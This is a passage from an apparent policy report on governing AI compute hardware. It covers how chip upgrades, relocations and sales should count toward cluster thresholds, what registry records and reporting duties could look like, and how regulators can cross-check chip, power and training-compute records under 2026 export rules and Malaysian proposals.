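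The operator also needs to know what it can do while it waits. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* proposes to let owners build parts of a site that emit no pollution before they have an air permit. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* says this could save developers months. A compute rule could let operators install racks, cooling and power lines during the notice period and delay only the chips, but a company that has already paid for the building may press the regulator hard for a favourable decision.

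Duties should begin sooner after an upgrade than they do for a modified plant, whose owner has 180 days to comply with the standards. A large training run takes two to six months, so a developer could finish one on the upgraded cluster within that time.

### Removed chips

At the end of the four-quarter upgrade, the operator still has 60,000 working H100s, equal to the site's original capacity. Suppose it moves them, 15,000 per quarter, to another of its buildings that already has 45,000. That building ends up with 105,000 H100s and 1.04 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is also above the limit. Its largest quarterly rise is 33 percent, so a 50 percent trigger measured per step again never fires, while one measured from the baseline fires in the second quarter.

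Relocated chips should count in full at the new site from the day of installation, and any exemption they had at the old site should end when they leave. Air-pollution law is more lenient about relocated equipment. Owners normally can't install diesel engines built to outdated standards after certain dates, but those dates don't apply to an engine that they move from one existing location to another.

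The old site shouldn't be able to deduct removed chips too easily either. Under the air permit rules, a unit counts as a replacement only if the old unit is permanently gone, disabled or barred from operation, and an old unit that returns to service counts as new (eCFR). If the chip operator stores its H100s in a side room, they should stay in the site's total until the operator sells them, moves them off site or destroys them.

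If a site's total already includes idle chips, restarting them does not change it. EPA used to treat restarting an idle plant as a reason for review. According to Jackson Walker, EPA dropped this policy in September 2025, so a restart now triggers review only if it involves a major modification. A compute rule that excludes switched-off chips from the total would need to treat a restart as added capacity.

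Engine rules go further and also govern what happens to some old engines after they are replaced. When a manufacturer supplies a tracked replacement under the exemption, the old engine block can return to use in the United States only in an engine that meets current standards or has its own exemption. Otherwise, the block must be destroyed or exported without its emissions label. The eCFR requires the manufacturer to list any old engines whose fate is unsettled in its annual reports. If an engine is still unsettled by the fifth report, its replacement counts toward a small quota for untracked engines.

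If a rule only requires large clusters to report, destroying 60,000 working H100s would be wasteful, since they would be worth about $930 million even at half their 2025 price. Tracking the chips is more reasonable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry that records a chip's new owner and location each time it is sold, and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year.

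Whether a regulator needs to track every chip depends on the threshold. If the operator sells its H100s in batches of 10,000 to six companies that have no others, none of the buyers comes near a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, so a regulator enforcing it has no reason to track them. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, governments could require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and each buyer would then have to report its batch as soon as it installed the chips together.

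## Recording hardware changes and checking the records

When one operator sells 10,000 H100s to another, the seller's list of departing chips should match the buyer's list of arriving ones. A regulator can compare the lists only if both companies identify the chips the same way. Baselines, reassessment triggers and run totals also depend on records of which chips a site had on a past date and what they were doing.

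### What a change record holds

Suppose the operator that replaces 1,200 H100s a week with chips twice as fast starts its upgrade on 4 January 2027. The delivery that takes the cluster over 10^20 FLOP/s would then come in the week of 30 August. The record of that delivery could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,200 serial numbers | To match the seller's list and recognise chips that have moved |
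| Type | Exact version, 31,648 TPP each | To calculate capacity |
| Location | Building, hall and rack | To group chips by site and to inspect them |
| Date in | 31 August 2027 | To find the day the cluster crossed the limit |
| Date out | Blank until removal | To know when to stop counting the chips |
| Network links | Main cluster, 400 Gbit/s per chip | To decide which chips form one cluster |
| User | The operator's own research team | To apply limits on customers |
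| Run served | Run name, with start and end dates | To add up a model's training compute |

A matching record would list the 1,200 H100s that left and where they went. Over fifty weeks the operator would make 120,000 entries, one for each chip that arrives or leaves. Inventory software can handle that many, but a regulator has little use for all of them. The operator could keep the serial numbers and send the regulator only totals for each type of chip, with the details available on request.

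The user and the run can change many times a day at a cloud site, so those two fields should come from the software that assigns jobs to chips. They also have to be kept after a chip is removed, because a chip removed in 2027 may have done part of the training for a model that its developer is still modifying in 2029. A sensible retention period would therefore end some years after the developer withdraws the model.

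### Who reports

Up to four companies may hold parts of this record. The chips' owner knows their serial numbers and purchase history. The data-centre operator knows the location, dates and usually the cabling. A cloud provider knows which customer used the chips and for how long, and the developer knows which model it was training. One company can fill all four roles, as xAI largely did at Colossus 1 before Anthropic took over the site's capacity.

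The simplest rule requires each company to report what it can see and makes one company responsible for the complete record. That company should probably be the data-centre operator for a cluster threshold and the developer for a run threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts companies that supply computing to themselves as "compute providers", so that an AI developer can't avoid the provider's duties by calling its use internal.

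Operators know least about the hardware they host in colocation, where they rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. An October 2026 advisory on Mondaq still tells them to find out which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because US export law can make an operator liable for what its tenants do. A drafter could let tenants send these details directly to the regulator, which would complete the record without revealing the tenants' business to the operator.

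When an owner sells chips, it should record the date and the buyer, and the buyer should open a new entry with the same serial numbers. The chips could stay in the seller's total until the buyer confirms the sale, which would give the seller a reason to follow up. When an owner leases out chips, its entry stays open and only the user and training run listed in it change. A customer that sublets its capacity would have to report the new user to the provider.

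The November 2026 export rule requires suppliers to pass on a warning rather than a record. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must tell recipients that anyone who later uses or transfers the chips for a restricted purpose has to obtain the licence. This duty covers resellers as well as the first exporter, so buyers should receive the warning with each unlicensed sale. Chips shipped before 19 November 2026 carry no such notice until someone resells them.

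### What each source of evidence can establish

A regulator needs other sources to check the operator's record against. These differ a good deal in what they can prove and how ready they are for use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and import records | That a company bought or received chips | Where the chips are now | In use, but incomplete |
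| Provider usage logs | Chip-hours and approximate operations | What data or methods the customer used | Billing data exist; sorting by type of work needs development |
| Power data | Large changes in activity | The number or type of chips | Meters exist; estimates are rough |
| Site inspection | Chips and cables present that day | Past computation | Usable now, but slow |
| Location checks | The region a chip is in | Its building, cluster or user | Demonstrated on H100s |
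| Hardware attestation | Which chips were connected | Who was using them | Research stage |

Purchase records are most complete near the factory, since a handful of companies design and make nearly all AI chips. They become less complete further along the supply chain. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". Even an accurate import record goes out of date once the chips leave the country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smuggled chips usually enter a third country legally before someone re-exports them.

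The idea of using providers' logs comes from Heim and colleagues, who call it compute accounting. Providers already record how long each customer uses their machines, because they bill for it. Suppose a provider has billed a customer for 10 million H100-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 7.1 × 10^25 in 8-bit. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer hasn't passed 10^26 operations on its machines. With a measured utilisation of 40 percent, the 16-bit estimate falls to 1.4 × 10^25.

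A provider also has to separate training from other work. Heim and colleagues think it could probably do this, and estimate the compute each job used, from basic technical data about how the hardware is running, without reading the customer's code. But they list reliable classification as an unsolved problem. Checking finer details, such as which data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, currently requires direct access to the customer's code and data. They suggest that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest.

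Power data are easy to collect, but it is hard to infer a site's computing capacity from them. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives rated power as 700 watts for an H100 or H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200, though chips often draw less. At those ratings, a site whose chips draw 42 megawatts could hold 60,000 H100s or 42,000 B200s. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so 42,000 B200s equal roughly 105,000 H100s. That would put the site above 10^20 FLOP/s, whereas 60,000 H100s would leave it well below. Metered power also includes the power used by other processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling.

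An inspector can verify the recorded type and number of chips without checking every one. If 1 percent of the chips at a site differ from the record, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector can also see which cables connect the racks. But inspection doesn't show what the chips have computed, so it suits a cluster threshold better than a run threshold.

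Location checks rely on modern GPUs being able to prove their identity cryptographically. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 3 milliseconds after the signal is sent means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply would rule out China, but it couldn't reliably separate southern Malaysia from Singapore. These checks are useful for export controls but help little with a domestic cluster threshold, because a chip can move between two halls, or join a larger cluster, without any visible change in its reply time.

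Hardware attestation would identify clusters directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the links between chips and other components so that an outsider can verify which of them worked together. Other mechanisms could report how much compute a training run used. The proposals come from an August 2024 workshop, and the paper leaves open how to resist tampering, protect trade secrets and support many network layouts.

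Changes to chip design also take years to reach commercial products. If only the new chips can attest, then ten weeks into the fifty-week replacement the regulator could verify 12,000 of the 60,000 chips by attestation and would need paper records for the rest. Location checks may spread faster because some existing chips support them.

### What rules and bills require

The November export rule requires monthly reports for some shipments. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil normally need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Katten explains that when this exception applies, the exporter must report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report for a shipment on 30 November 2026 was therefore due the next day, while the report for a shipment on 1 December isn't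 due until 4 January 2027.

According to the National Law Review, the report must name:

- the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users
- the final destination and the date
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP and the quantity.

These details are enough to calculate the total capacity a company has shipped to a country. But they don't include serial numbers, network links or training runs, and a stock code identifies only the chip model. If an American cloud company sends 5,000 H100s to Malaysia, BIS learns that 79 million TPP arrived there. It gets no new monthly report if the company then moves 2,000 of those chips from serving customers to training its own model. Reporting after shipment is older than AI chips, and eCFR's *High performance computers* requires similar reports for exports of certain computers.

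The same rule requires a separate report that is closer to a record of use. In it, suppliers that rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. For other customers, Katten recommends that operators track the computing allocated to each corporate group across all linked sites. Holland & Knight reads the rule as requiring information about control as well as ownership, so a record that lists only shareholders may be incomplete.

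The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would add checks on where exported chips are. The text introduced in 2025 would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law (U.S. Congress). A House committee approved a substitute version by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November, the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

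Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the House a more flexible text in June, though the final wording may differ. The June version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The term covers signal-based location checks as well as regular on-site audits and statements by trusted companies. The amendment would also let the department record each chip's location and current end-user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips.

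That would be the closest thing in US law to a running record of individual chips. It would still omit network links and training runs, and the text excludes chips inside the United States, so a regulator enforcing a domestic cluster threshold would need its own register. The text doesn't direct the department to require "kill switches", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

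The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia already requires 30 days' notice before anyone exports high-performance American AI chips. In November 2026 the government announced that it also wants to know which chips enter the country. Companies planning data centres would disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that they would also disclose power consumption and the names of the largest customers, and that the government intends to monitor sites throughout their lifetimes. The minister hasn't said whether operators would have to provide GPU models and serial numbers.

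The disclosure would cover only GPUs under US export controls. The Straits Times expects the data-centre bill to reach Parliament in 2027.

A count of imports, like any count of acquisitions, rises when an operator replaces chips. The old chips would come off the count through export notices if they left the country, but not if the operator scrapped them or sold them to another Malaysian site. The register therefore needs to record the date each chip leaves a site.

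The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require much more. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At facilities housing covered chip clusters, inspectors would first establish whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can do some of the checking. Operators upgrading hardware would then move chips in and out under inspection, so the regulator would see the change as it happened.

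### When the records disagree

Suppose a site's file lists 20,000 H100s. For one 30-day month, the electricity company reports average power of 28.1 megawatts, and the developer reports 2.75 × 10^25 training operations. The regulator knows from earlier months that training there runs at about 40 percent utilisation and that the site draws about 1.8 watts for every watt of the chips' rated power.

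| Record | Expected from 20,000 H100s | Reported | H100s implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | – | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Power | 25.2 MW | 28.1 MW | 22,300 |
| Training operations | 2.05 × 10^25 | 2.75 × 10^25 | 26,800 |

The number of operations is 34 percent higher than expected, a difference too large to attribute to the 30 percent error that the European Commission allows in estimates. Hidden chips could explain it, but so could several ordinary events.

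| Possible explanation | Effect on power | Effect on operations | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer chips arrived during the month | Up | Up sharply | Delivery papers and serial numbers |
| The chips were busier than usual | Up a little | Up | Provider's usage logs |
| Part of the training used 8-bit arithmetic | Little change | Up | Developer's training settings |
| Part of the run took place elsewhere | None | Up | The other site's logs |
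| Hot weather or another tenant's machines | Up | None | Separate meters |
| The reports cover different dates | Either way | Either way | Start and end times |

Several of these explanations fit the numbers. Utilisation of 54 percent, which is within the normal range for training runs, would account for all the operations. Using 8-bit arithmetic for about a third of the month would also account for them, if something else, such as the weather, raised the power. Conversely, a site may draw far less power than its imported chips would use because the chips are still in boxes, where Tom's Hardware notes they can stay for some time.

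The regulator asks for the usage logs. They show that 8,000 H100s stopped running at the end of day 10 and that 8,000 newer chips started on day 11, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and a rated power of 1,000 watts. At 40 percent utilisation, the H100s performed 1.50 × 10^25 operations during the month and the newer chips 1.24 × 10^25, for a total of 2.75 × 10^25 when calculated from unrounded figures. The chips' average rated power was 15.6 megawatts, which corresponds to 28.1 megawatts at the meter. Delivery papers confirm the date, and all three records now agree.

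The site's capacity has risen by 51 percent to 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is still far below 10^20. No cluster has crossed the limit, although a 50 percent threshold measured from the baseline would have been met. Whether the operator broke any rule depends on when it had to report the change. If reports are due quarterly and the quarter hasn't ended, the operator wasn't late, even though its file was out of date.

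A regulator should therefore respond to a mismatch by asking questions, and send inspectors if answers are missing or conflict with outside evidence. Malaysia's minister has taken a similar approach to suspected re-exports. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that he insists on seeing the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. The November export rule is stricter with suppliers, since a data centre's failure to provide customer information counts against the sale until the supplier resolves it. For a domestic threshold, a missing log should probably count for less if the operator can show that a system failed and supply other records for the same days.

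Figures can also match because they share the same error. If the developer in this example had calculated its operations from the 20,000 H100s in the outdated file, it would have reported 2.05 × 10^25. The declared chips and the training total would have agreed, and the 11 percent rise in power could have looked like the effect of a hot month. The comparison works only if the figures come from separate sources, such as a meter that the electricity company reads and a calculation of training operations from the model's size and data.
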